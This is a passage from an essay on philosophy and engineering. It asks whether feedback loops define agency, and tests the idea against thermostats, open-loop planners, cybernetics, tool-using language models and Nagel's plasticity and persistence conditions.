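# Thermostats and open-loop planners as counterexamples to feedback-based criteria of agency

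## Feedback, open-loop planning and the two counterexamples

In philosophy and in artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that does things, rather than one that things only happen to. Most people would call a person or a dog an agent, but not a rock rolling down a hill. The cases in between are harder, and one family of definitions tries to settle them using feedback. Under these definitions, a system is an agent when its actions change what it senses and what it senses changes its actions. A driver who watches the road and corrects the steering meets this test. So does the bacterium *E. coli*, which couples sensing to movement to travel up chemical gradients, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes.

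According to the feedback criterion, a system is an agent if and only if it acts in a closed loop with its environment, meaning that it senses the results of its own actions and adjusts to them. The claim that a closed loop is sufficient for agency needs a separate defence from the claim that it is necessary.

The thermostat is the standard objection to the claim that feedback is sufficient for agency. It forms a closed loop with the room it heats, yet few people would call it an agent in any strong sense. The open-loop planner is the objection to the claim that feedback is necessary. It compares courses of action in advance, chooses one, and carries it out without sensing, yet it may pursue a goal effectively, and perhaps dangerously. The two objections are independent. Someone could accept the thermostat as an agent and still deny that a loop is necessary, or could add a condition that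 excludes the thermostat and still insist on the loop.

Authors do not always assert both halves. The lecture notes *Agents* come close, since they define agency as a system's capacity to maintain a continuous feedback loop with its environment, although the next sentence adds a goal or a measure of performance. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1996 definition of an autonomous agent also centres on a loop. Developers who build on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, now commonly identify agents by the loop. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as typically LLMs that use tools in a loop, based on feedback from their environment. It contrasts them with "workflows", in which a programmer sets the path in advance. One of those workflows nevertheless contains a loop, in which a second LLM criticises the first one's answer and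 the first one tries again, so Anthropic evidently does not count every system with a loop as an agent. The software developer Simon Willison settled on the definition that an LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In an earlier note, he had set the "tools in a loop" formula beside an older academic definition whose list of agents includes worms, dogs, thermostats and countries.

### How a thermostat and an engine governor work

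A thermostat is a regulator, a device that keeps some quantity within a range around a target value, called the set point, despite disturbances. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a gas-heated house on a morning when it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside. At 6 a.m. the set point rises from 55 to 65. The room is now below the set point, so the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the room warms to slightly above 65, when the thermostat shuts the valve. The room then cools to slightly below 65, the thermostat reopens the valve, and the cycle repeats. Åström and Murray (2006) add in *Feedback Systems* that heating plants and sensors respond with a delay, so a good thermostat turns the heater off a little before the room reaches the set point.

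The governor that James Watt's workshop adapted to the steam engine around 1788 does a similar job for speed. Two weighted balls swing on arms around a shaft that the engine turns, and the faster the shaft spins, the further out they swing. If someone connects another machine to the engine, the extra load slows it, the balls drop, and levers attached to them open the steam valve wider. More steam enters and the engine recovers most of its lost speed.

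The governor recovers only part of the lost speed. The valve stays wider open only while the balls stay lower, which requires the shaft to turn more slowly than before. A small error is therefore inherent in the design. Later inventors removed it with mechanisms that add up the error over time and keep correcting until it is gone.

The simple thermostat and the governor both work by feedback. With a thermostat, the furnace changes the temperature, which in turn determines whether the furnace stays on. Neither device contains a model of what it regulates or compares possible courses of action.

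Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, judge that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent, because it only reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. They acknowledge that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a checklist and also finds that a thermostat falls short of the minimum for agency. A thermostat has a set point and senses the effect of its own switching, but nothing in it appraises whether a change is significant. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, does count a thermostat as an agent, with a built-in preference for a pleasant temperature, even though it arguably does not know that it has this preference.

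Kagan and colleagues base their point about "most people" on a plausible intuition, not a survey. The disagreement is also partly about what the word "agent" is for. The textbook deliberately uses it for everything from thermostats to whole societies, so the thermostat is a problem only for those who want "agent" to pick out something more special.

### Three ways to heat a room

Feedback is only one way to keep a room warm, and a small calculation shows how it differs from the alternatives. Suppose a room loses heat at the rate c × (T − outside), where T is the room's temperature, "outside" is the outdoor temperature, and c measures how easily heat escapes. With the window shut, c is 1. The target is 20 degrees Celsius. The room settles at the temperature where heat enters as fast as it escapes, and the calculation ignores the time this takes.

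The simplest heater runs on a timer and supplies 20 units of heat whatever happens. This is open-loop control, in which the sequence of actions is fixed at the start and the heater senses nothing while it runs. A room heated this way settles at T = outside + 20/c.

A proportional thermostat varies the heat instead of switching it on and off. At room temperature T, it supplies 9 × (20 − T) units, so a colder room gets more. This is closed-loop control, or feedback. Setting the heat supplied equal to the heat lost, c × (T − outside), gives a steady temperature of T = (180 + c × outside)/(9 + c).

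The last heater has its thermometer outdoors and supplies 20 − outside units of heat. This is feedforward control, which senses a disturbance and compensates for it in advance, without sensing the result. The formula assumes that c is 1, and the room settles at T = outside + (20 − outside)/c.

| Conditions | Timer (open loop) | Thermostat (closed loop) | Outdoor thermometer (feedforward) |
|---|---|---|---|
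| 0 degrees outside, window shut (c = 1) | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| −10 degrees outside, window shut (c = 1) | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 0 degrees outside, window open (c = 2) | 10 | about 16.4 | 10 |

In the conditions its designer planned for, the timer is perfect and the thermostat is the worst of the three, but the timer fails as soon as anything changes. The feedforward heater handles the cold perfectly because it measures it, but it doesn't measure the effect of the open window, so there it does no better than the timer. The thermostat always has some error, but the error stays small.

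The thermostat's error has the same source as the governor's. At exactly 20 degrees it would supply no heat, so it needs an error to work. A stronger response shrinks the error, so with 99 in place of 9, the room in the first row would settle at 19.8 degrees. The textbook chapter's cruise-control figures show the same trade-off. A 1% slope slows the open-loop car by 5 miles per hour and the closed-loop car by about 0.05, but the closed-loop car also runs about 0.6 miles per hour below its set speed on a level road.

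Engineers cannot strengthen the response without limit, because real systems respond with a delay, and a strong correction that arrives late can increase the error. This happens when a loudspeaker feeds back into its own microphone and squeals. The astronomer G. B. Airy found that a governor could become unstable in this way, and wrote that the machine "became perfectly wild". He wanted to use it to turn telescopes at a steady speed against the earth's rotation.

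Feedback also depends on its sensor. If the thermostat hangs near a fireplace and reads 5 degrees too warm, the room in the first row settles at 13.5 degrees, while the timer, which has no sensor, still heats it to 20. The chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

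Murrill, in *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory*, explains that an advantage of feedback is that the designer does not need to list the disturbances that might occur. Feedforward can prevent an error, but only if the designer has foreseen the disturbance, can measure it, and knows how much correction it requires. The lecture slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* add that feedback acts only after an error has occurred, and that it cannot be used where the controlled quantity cannot be measured. In practice, engineers usually combine the two. A heater that supplies (20 − outside) + 9 × (20 − T) units holds the room at exactly 20 degrees in the first two rows of the table and at about 18.2 with the window open, which is better than either method does alone.

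Comparing the heaters also makes the feedback criterion more precise. In a closed loop, sensing must affect action, and action must affect sensing. The thermostat meets both conditions. The heater controlled by an outdoor thermometer meets only the first, because heating the room does not change the outdoor temperature. It therefore fails the test even though it constantly responds to its surroundings. The heater on a timer meets neither condition.

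Usage of "open-loop" varies. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* calls any controller open-loop if it does not measure the quantity it controls, which would include the feedforward heater. The narrower sense, which allows no sensing at all during the run, suits the counterexample better because the planner then has no way to correct its actions as it carries them out.

### The planner that runs blind

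The timer is not a counterexample to the claim that agency requires a feedback loop, since hardly anyone would call it an agent. An open-loop planner also acts without feedback but arrives at its actions differently.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, such as the thermostat's formula. In LaValle's (2020) *A plan*, a plan may be a simple sequence of actions, or its actions may depend on the state of the world or, where the system cannot measure that state, on whatever information it has. LaValle (2020), in *Defining a plan*, writes the general form as u = π(x, k), where u is the action, x is the state and k is the step number. A fixed sequence is the special case in which u depends only on k, so an open-loop plan is a policy that ignores observations.

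Now suppose a planner controls the heater overnight. It has a world model, a part of the system that predicts how its surroundings will develop, including under its own actions. Here the model is the heat-loss formula with c = 1 and an outdoor forecast of 0 degrees until midnight and −10 afterwards. The planner compares three schedules. Twenty units all night would give a room temperature of 20 degrees before midnight and 10 after. Thirty units all night would give 30 and then 20. Twenty units before midnight and thirty after would give 20 throughout. The planner commits to the third schedule and runs it without a thermometer.

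If the forecast is right and the window stays shut, the planner keeps the room at 20 degrees all night, whereas the thermostat would have let it sit at 18 and then 17. If someone leaves the window open, the planner does not detect the change, and the room settles at 10 degrees and then 5, compared with about 16.4 and 14.5 under the thermostat.

A person could set a timer to the same schedule, and nobody watching the two heaters overnight could tell them apart. But the planner produced its schedule beforehand by comparing predicted results, and would have produced a different one given a different forecast or target. For the timer, the person made that comparison. This difference can't be seen from behaviour during the run alone, and it makes the planner a much better counterexample than the timer.

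The planner had some information about the world, including a forecast and perhaps a reading of the room taken before it began. An initial reading gives the planner its starting state, but only readings taken during the plan close the loop, because they reflect the effects of the plan's own actions and so show how it is going. LaValle (2020), in *Open-loop control laws*, notes that once the initial state is given, the actions determine the whole course of the system. This holds in theory, where the model is correct by definition.

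Much ordinary engineering practice falls between the two. The tutorial chapter *Model Predictive Control* describes a controller in "partial feedforward mode", which reads its sensors, calculates a sequence of future actions, applies the first several without correction, and then reads its sensors again. It gets no feedback between readings but operates in a closed loop over longer periods, so whether it counts as open-loop depends on the period considered. A criterion that requires a yes-or-no answer has to specify that period.

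*Acting with Reasoning*, from the same textbook as the thermostat with preferences, describes two extremes. One is a robot that works out its position purely from its own movements, much like the open-loop planner. The other is a purely reactive system that responds to what it senses and keeps no internal record, much like the thermostat. The robot's wheels slip, its errors accumulate, and its position estimates soon become useless, although a route on a map may still help it. LaValle (2020), in *Motivation*, holds that most problems in the physical world need some form of feedback. This claim allows for exceptions, and a single exception is enough to support the objection that feedback is not necessary for agency.

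### Agency, goals and danger

Three questions about a blind planner are easily confused: whether it is an agent, whether it has a goal, and whether it is dangerous. Answering one does not settle the others.

*Agents Situated in Environments* treats agency and goals separately. An agent may or may not be "purposive", meaning that it has preferences or goals, and whether to describe it that way is a modelling assumption that suits some applications and not others. A drug-sniffing dog, for example, is worth modelling as purposive in one application but can be treated as part of the environment in another. On this approach, one could say that the overnight planner has a goal, since its target of 20 degrees determines which schedule it picks, and leave open whether it is an agent.

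How dangerous a system is depends on what its actions do to people and things, not on whether it is called an agent. For example, a thermostat with a faulty sensor could wreck a chemical plant.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open-loop AI systems are less likely to threaten human survival because they cannot revise their plans in light of results, so a person has to step in to improve them. The argument shifts between the ability to correct a plan while it is under way and the ability to improve from one plan to the next without human help. A planner with neither ability could still do great harm in a single run if its model were accurate enough and its plan harmful. The argument is stronger when applied to improvement, since a person who has to approve each new version has a chance to refuse. But the post concedes that people will keep improving open-loop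 systems, and that these can still become dangerous.

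## The case for the feedback loop as the mark of an agent

The case for feedback began as an attempt to defend the idea of purpose. By the 1940s many scientists distrusted talk of purposes because it seemed to make a later event, such as reaching a target, the cause of an earlier one, such as turning towards it. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purpose does not require backward causation. One of their examples is a torpedo that steers by signals from the ship it is chasing. Each signal arrives before the turn it causes, so the torpedo can have a goal and still work by ordinary mechanics.

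### Purpose and negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified behaviour from the outside, by how a thing's outputs relate to its inputs. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which rules out a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but works towards no final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can equally well fire it at random, so the goal does not belong to the gun, whereas the torpedo is purposeful in itself.

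They then divided purposeful behaviour into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. They used "feedback" to mean negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. Positive feedback, as in some electrical amplifiers, adds to the original signal and corrects nothing. They kept the old word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

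Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", yet they also listed a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. One example is a snake striking at a frog. The strike is so fast that a nerve signal from the eye probably could not reach the muscles in time to change it. Another example is a machine set to hit a glowing object, although the machine cannot detect light.

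The general claim rests on the premise that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time" to direct the behaviour. This wording partly resolves the tension, because non-feedback behaviour lacks such signals only while it is under way. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, so it satisfies the general claim even though its strike is non-feedback behaviour.

But looking before striking is not feedback as they defined it. By looking, the snake learns where the frog is, but it cannot learn how far off its strike will be, because the strike has not begun. Their reason supports only the weaker claim that purposeful behaviour needs information about its goal. A planner that starts with a forecast and a target meets that requirement. The machine that cannot detect light is a harder case, since it never receives a signal from the goal. The person who aimed it must have had the information,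 so it is hard to see how the machine differs from an aimed gun.

The paper has stronger evidence that feedback works well. Continuous feedback is more effective than a single look, especially when the goal moves. People also seem to use it to carry out deliberate movements. When patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. A target-following machine that overcorrects misses its target in the same way. Because of this similarity, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

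"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) treats prediction as a refinement of feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires more prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Nothing corrects the stone after it leaves the hand, so that part of the action relies on prediction instead of feedback. An open-loop planner relies on prediction in this way for its whole run. The paper's scheme has no category for a system that predicts without feedback, since it divides only feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds.

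### Constant results from varying actions

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, gave the argument a mathematical form in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). He described any behaving system with two equations. Let s be what the system senses, a its action and d a disturbance from outside. The system's equation is a = f(s), so what it senses determines what it does. The environment's equation is s = g(a) + h(d), so what the system senses depends partly on its own action and partly on the disturbance. If g is zero, the action has no effect on what the system senses, and there is no loop. Powers called this the open-loop case, in the broad sense that includes the feedforward heater.

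The proportional thermostat from the heating example fits these equations. With the window shut, the room temperature is s = a + d, where a is the heat supplied and d is the outdoor temperature. The thermostat's rule is a = 9 × (20 − s). Together these give s = 18 + d/10, so only a tenth of any change in outdoor temperature reaches the room. For a heater that always supplies 20 units, s = 20 + d, so the whole change reaches the room.

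In the second equation, s changes whenever d does if a stays the same, so fixed commands cannot give constant results when disturbances vary. To hold s steady, the action must change to cancel the disturbance, and a strong negative feedback loop makes it do so. Powers summarized this by saying that control systems control what they sense and vary their output as much as this requires. In his experiments, people used a control stick to move a bar of light on a screen while a computer generated a random disturbance. He estimated that their feedback was typically at least 30 times as strong as a one-to-one response, compared with 9 times for the thermostat, so that only about 3% of the disturbance got through.

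Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal keeps its food supply at two pellets a minute and has to press 10 times for each pellet, so it presses 20 times a minute. If the experimenter raises the requirement to 20 presses per pellet, the animal should press 40 times a minute. If the requirement stays at 10 and the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, pressing should fall to 10 times a minute, and with two free pellets it should stop. Powers reported that known results fit this pattern, although on extreme schedules the effort of pressing itself becomes a disturbance. The pressing varies a great deal while the food supply hardly changes, which suggests that the animal's goal is the food supply.

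Feedback lets observers identify a system's goal by disturbing some quantity and seeing whether the system restores it. An open-loop planner does not correct for the disturbance, so the test reveals no goal in it even if it has one. That is a good reason to prefer feedback systems for experiments, but it does not show that the planner lacks a goal.

An observer who ignores feedback can also misread behaviour. Powers imagined a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head, so it must turn its head to follow a passing bug. If the bird tracks the bug well, the bug's image barely moves across the retina, so the image's movement can explain little of the turn. The smooth match between the movements of bug and head reflects the geometry of the loop and reveals little about the bird's nervous system. Powers thought that such loops were nearly universal in living things. To treat an organism as open-loop,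 a researcher would have to show that its behaviour has no effect on the stimuli that drive it, which he believed was impossible in any normal circumstance.

The equations require the action to vary with the disturbance, but they don't specify where the system gets its information about it. The feedforward heater and the overnight planner needed only an outdoor thermometer or a forecast, as long as nothing else changed. Feedback becomes necessary only when disturbances matter and nobody has foreseen or measured them.

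Driving shows how common that situation is. An engineer who knew a route exactly could program every turn in advance. But once there are other vehicles on the road, in positions nobody knew beforehand, the car needs sensors and some way to adjust. Someone who thinks of an agent as a system that reaches its target across a wide range of surroundings will therefore expect agents to use feedback. This view also includes systems that adapt without planning. A tree regrows a lost limb and shifts its roots when its water source moves, as far as anyone knows without comparing possible courses of action. But the view treats the feedback loop as a means to reliable success, so a system that succeeded reliably without feedback would be a problem for the criterion.

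### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Computer scientists in the 1990s came to the feedback loop from a different problem, that of distinguishing software agents from other programs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected about ten existing definitions and checked whether several of them would count a payroll program as an agent. A popular textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, defined an agent as anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program meets this definition.

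Their own definition of an autonomous agent requires a system to be situated in an environment and be part of it. The system must sense that environment and act on it over time, so a single burst of activity is not enough. It must pursue its own agenda, which can be an evolved drive, as in animals, or a goal set by a designer. It must also act so as to affect what it senses in the future, which closes the feedback loop.

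A payroll program does not qualify as an agent. One could say that it senses and acts, since it takes in hours and rates and puts out payments, but its output does not normally affect what it later receives as input. It also fails the requirement to act over time, since it runs once and then, in their words, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that monitored a person's typing and made corrections as they typed might well qualify. Their own program Sumpy did qualify, because it moved around a computer's file system compressing and backing up files, which changed what it would find there later.

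Franklin and Graesser accepted that whether something is an agent depends on its environment. A robot whose only sensors are visual is not an agent in an environment without light. The robot may be working perfectly, but it cannot sense anything, so its actions cannot affect what it senses.

This consequence is harder to accept if the lights go out partway through a task. Suppose the robot has looked at a room, planned a route to the far door and covered half of it when the room goes dark. It keeps to the route and reaches the door. By the definition, it stopped being an agent when the lights went out, although its goal and plan stayed the same. Someone who finds this odd already has some sympathy for the idea that an open-loop planner can be an agent. A defender of the definition can answer that the robot now depends on luck, because it would walk into anything that had moved since it last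 looked.

### A thermostat on a website

A thought experiment isolates what the feedback loop adds to a computation. A website where people type in a room's temperature and read off the correct heater setting would perform the same calculation as a thermostat. But whatever inclination people have to treat the thermostat as an agent mostly disappears with the website, because it isn't connected to any room. Similarly, most people regard a route-finding app as a tool, even though searching a map for the best route is far more sophisticated than what a thermostat does.

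Both examples suggest that agency depends on how a system is connected to the world as well as on what it computes, but they are weaker evidence for feedback in particular. The website lacks both the thermometer and the heater, so we cannot tell from it which of the two matters. An open-loop planner still controls the heater and lacks only the thermometer. Testing the feedback criterion would therefore require imagining a website that controls a real heater from a forecast, and intuitions about that case are much less clear.

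In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, Milička (2024) drew a similar contrast between a thermostat and a language model. The thermostat is Milička's example of a simple agent, because a sensor and a switch connect it to the world. A language model on its own lacks agency "in the cybernetic sense", however much it has learned about the world from text. In an ordinary chat, a person supplies the missing connection by reading the output, acting on it and typing in what happened. The same would be true of the thermostat website if someone stood by the heater and followed its instructions. The loop would then run through the person, and the agent would be the person, website and heater together.

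### Language models that use tools in a loop

Software developers close the loop by giving the model tools. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that "the agent loop" is at the heart of every AI agent and described how it works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model first sends it the user's request, along with general instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the earlier text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

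This is a closed loop in the strict sense, because when the model changes a program and then runs it, the error messages that come back are results of its own change. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison attributes the usefulness of coding agents to their ability to run code. Without that ability, a model's code is of limited value, but with it the model can keep revising until the software demonstrably works. Nobody has to list the model's possible mistakes in advance, which is the advantage that engineers claim for feedback in general.

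The definition spread quickly. At an Anthropic conference in May 2025, after a series of talks that used "agents" without defining it, Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined agents as models using tools in a loop. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* later gave almost the same definition and said the field was converging on it. Willison (2025) had previously gathered 211 definitions from people on Twitter and sorted them into 13 groups with the help of an AI model. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, he explains that "to achieve a goal" in his own version means that the loop has a stopping condition. He also argues that the loop gives the model a basic form of memory, because its input includes its earlier steps each time round.

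Some statements from the same companies leave out the loop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described agents as AI systems that can do work for people independently. For a study of how customers use its models, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defined an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. This definition suited the data, because the researchers could not reliably group a customer's requests into sessions and so had to study tool uses one at a time. A footnote describes the definition as compatible with Willison's. For most existing products, the two definitions probably cover the same systems, but they differ over a model that sends a fixed batch of commands and never reads the results. Such a model has tools and takes actions but does not run in a loop.

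Developers needed a word to distinguish one way of building software from another, and the loop marks that difference well. Their definition should not be read as a theory of agency. Willison himself treated agency as a separate question. Humans have it, he wrote, because they can form their own goals and take responsibility for pursuing them, and AI agents can do neither, despite the name. The definition's popularity shows that loops are useful to people who build with language models, but it is not evidence that a system without a loop cannot be an agent.

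A more demanding definition comes from Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as having four components:

- a goal, which may be incomplete or change over time
- a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system is running
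- a memory that persists from one interaction to the next
- an interface with the environment, made up of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive

The agent runs these in a persistent control loop, but for Foster a loop is not enough. For example, a Kubernetes operator is a program that manages a cluster of computers. It compares the cluster's actual state with the desired state and applies known corrections when they differ, much as a thermostat does for a room. The definition excludes it because a developer fixed its policy in advance.

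Foster similarly excludes a robot that follows a preset path, because someone specified its course of action beforehand. That reason does not apply to an open-loop planner, which works out its own course of action from a goal. Foster even allows a policy generator to produce a complete plan. Only the requirement of a persistent loop could exclude the planner in this account, and the examples of the operator and the robot do not separately support that requirement.

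### The thermostat as a minimal agent

People who hold that a feedback loop is sufficient for agency can accept that a thermostat is an agent, as Franklin and Graesser did. They placed humans, with their many senses and conflicting drives, at the high end of their range of agents, and the thermostat, with one or two senses, a single action and an "absurdly simple control structure", at the low end. They remarked that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition, and conceded that the class of all agents is too large to be useful as it stands.

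They added conditions to mark out smaller classes, such as agents that learn, agents that plan, or mobile agents that do both. Mathematicians often work this way, defining a very general kind of object and then proving theorems about those with some further property. Franklin and Graesser cited an earlier classification by José Brustoloni in which the thermostat would fall into the lowest group, "regulation agents", which react to each input as it comes and neither plan nor learn. Next come planning agents, then adaptive agents, which learn as well as plan.

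On this view, someone who denies that a thermostat is an agent may have one of the smaller classes in mind. Powers's work suggests one way to draw a line, based on where the target comes from. A person sets a thermostat's target from outside, whereas an organism's target comes from internal processes and nobody else can set it directly.

The reply has a flaw in its details, however. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, every agent has four properties. One is being goal-oriented, which they explained as not simply acting in response to the environment. A simple thermostat only responds to its environment, so either it lacks a property that all agents are supposed to have, or being goal-oriented requires less than their explanation suggests.

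A bigger limitation is that adding conditions can only shrink the class of agents, so it can separate people from thermostats but can't admit a system that the basic definition excludes. In Franklin and Graesser's scheme, a planning agent must first be an agent, so its actions must affect what it later senses. The scheme therefore excludes a planner that never senses again after it starts, however well it plans.

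In the 1943 classification, purposeful behaviour is the broader class, and behaviour that uses feedback is one part of it. An open-loop planner can therefore count as purposeful without feedback, like the striking snake. Supporters of the feedback criterion could adopt this classification and hold that the planner has a purpose but is not an agent. They would then need to explain why something should need feedback to be called an agent but not to have a purpose.

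## Repairing the criterion with flexibility or goals of the system's own

One response to the thermostat is to keep the feedback loop as a necessary condition of agency and add a condition that the thermostat fails. Some authors add flexibility, the ability to change behaviour when circumstances change. Others require that the goal belong to the system itself and not to its builder or user. A dispute from 1950 shows why feedback alone seemed insufficient.

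### Taylor's objection and the reply

In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purpose by what an observer can see from outside. The philosopher Richard Taylor challenged almost every step of their paper in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out, for instance, that their definition of behaviour would cover a motionless object if other things moved around it.

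Taylor's most important objection was that it is hard to say what goal an inanimate thing has without tacitly bringing in people's purposes. A flush toilet illustrates the problem. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains that a float in the tank falls with the water after a flush and opens a valve, then rises with the water until the valve shuts. One could say that the goal is to bring the water up to the line marked inside the tank, but one could equally say that it is to lift the float or to shut the valve, because all three happen together. The marked line seems the obvious choice only because people know what the tank is for.

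Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the human driver.

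The example is persuasive because the car follows the man wherever he goes. But it assumes part of what Taylor had questioned, since it gives the car a "clear purpose" before the analysis begins. Whoever built the mechanical version would also have chosen its target. Taylor accepted their complaint that he had offered no account of purpose, and supplied one based on desire and belief. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This account no longer relies on feedback. Philosophers who wanted to keep feedback central looked for extra conditions that an observer could check.

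### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed the best-known conditions of this sort, plasticity and persistence. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel wanted a definition based on behaviour because observers cannot see whatever program might control an organism. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting points, and persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to whatever might keep it from the goal.

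Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both properties with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it.

A marble in a bowl also has both properties. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and returns there if someone pushes it. To exclude such cases, Nagel added that the variables governing the system must be independent, so that the value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others. Bedau considered several readings of this condition and found that each failed. If the condition requires any two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because both gravity and the local temperature affect its swing. If it requires two independent forces that restore the system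 to its goal, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies, even though adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

Nagel's later version allowed disturbances and corrections to depend on each other only through the system's own structure. In Watt's governor, for example, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms once someone disconnects the governor from the engine, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built and not from a law of nature. Bedau answered that a marble in a bowl passes the same test, since the marble no longer returns to the bottom once someone smashes the bowl.

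Nagel counted the governor as goal-directed, so he never meant his conditions to exclude regulators. A thermostat shows plasticity, because it brings a room towards its set point from above or below, and persistence, because it compensates for a cold night. Good feedback loops have both properties, so adding them to the criterion does not exclude the thermostat.

### Responding to new circumstances

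Later authors required a wider range of behaviour. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described agents as autonomous, reactive, proactive and social. A reactive system responds to changes in its environment, a proactive one takes the initiative to pursue its goals, and a social one interacts with other agents. A thermostat is reactive but not social. However, a robot working alone on another planet would not be social either, so the social requirement suits cooperative software better than agents in general.

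The AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 list is more demanding. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarizes its requirements for a goal-directed system as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Flexibility here means adapting plans as circumstances change instead of repeating the same pattern. The 2025 list of indicators of consciousness in AI by Patrick Butlin and co-authors includes one for agency, which gives special weight to responding flexibly to competing goals. This indicator is meant as evidence of consciousness, not as a definition of an agent, but it describes an ability that a thermostat lacks. A hungry, frightened animal has to trade one need against the other, whereas a thermostat has only one set point. But a thermostat that balanced warmth against the price of gas by a fixed formula would have two goals, so "flexibly"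 has to mean more than weighing two numbers.

A 2021 literature review by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman treats generalization as one of the properties that people expect of goal-directed systems. The post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks it up in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any competent opponent. The post suggests that a system is goal-directed if one can predict its behavior in new circumstances from what would best achieve its goal.

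Flexibility in this sense concerns what a system would do, which may differ from anything it has done so far. Kagan and colleagues make a similar point about agency using poker. The best player at the table may lose because of bad cards, so recognizing that player's skill requires considering how the game would have gone with other cards.

In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how a thermostat would behave in new circumstances. Their thermostat turns on the heating below 70 degrees Fahrenheit and the air conditioning above 74. If its thermometer sticks at 67, it runs the heater indefinitely, however hot the house becomes. The thermostat has no way to detect that hours of heating should have raised the reading.

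They compare this with the digger wasps that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied. A wasp drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, inspects the inside, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. A version of the story that circulated among computer scientists left out the second colony.

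Yudkowsky and Soares say that the wasp that broke the routine behaved as though she had learned from experience, but they caution that she may have been following a slightly higher-level rule for skipping a step when a routine keeps failing. They add that it would be strange if two colonies of one species differed greatly in intelligence, and that the wasps that failed may have had a glitch in one unusual situation.

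The same doubt applies to the stuck thermometer. An engineer could add a timer that shuts off the heater if the reading has not changed for three hours. The improved thermostat would no longer heat the house forever, but hardly anyone would call it an agent. Passing a single test of flexibility is weak evidence of agency, because one extra rule may be enough to pass it.

### Changing what an action does

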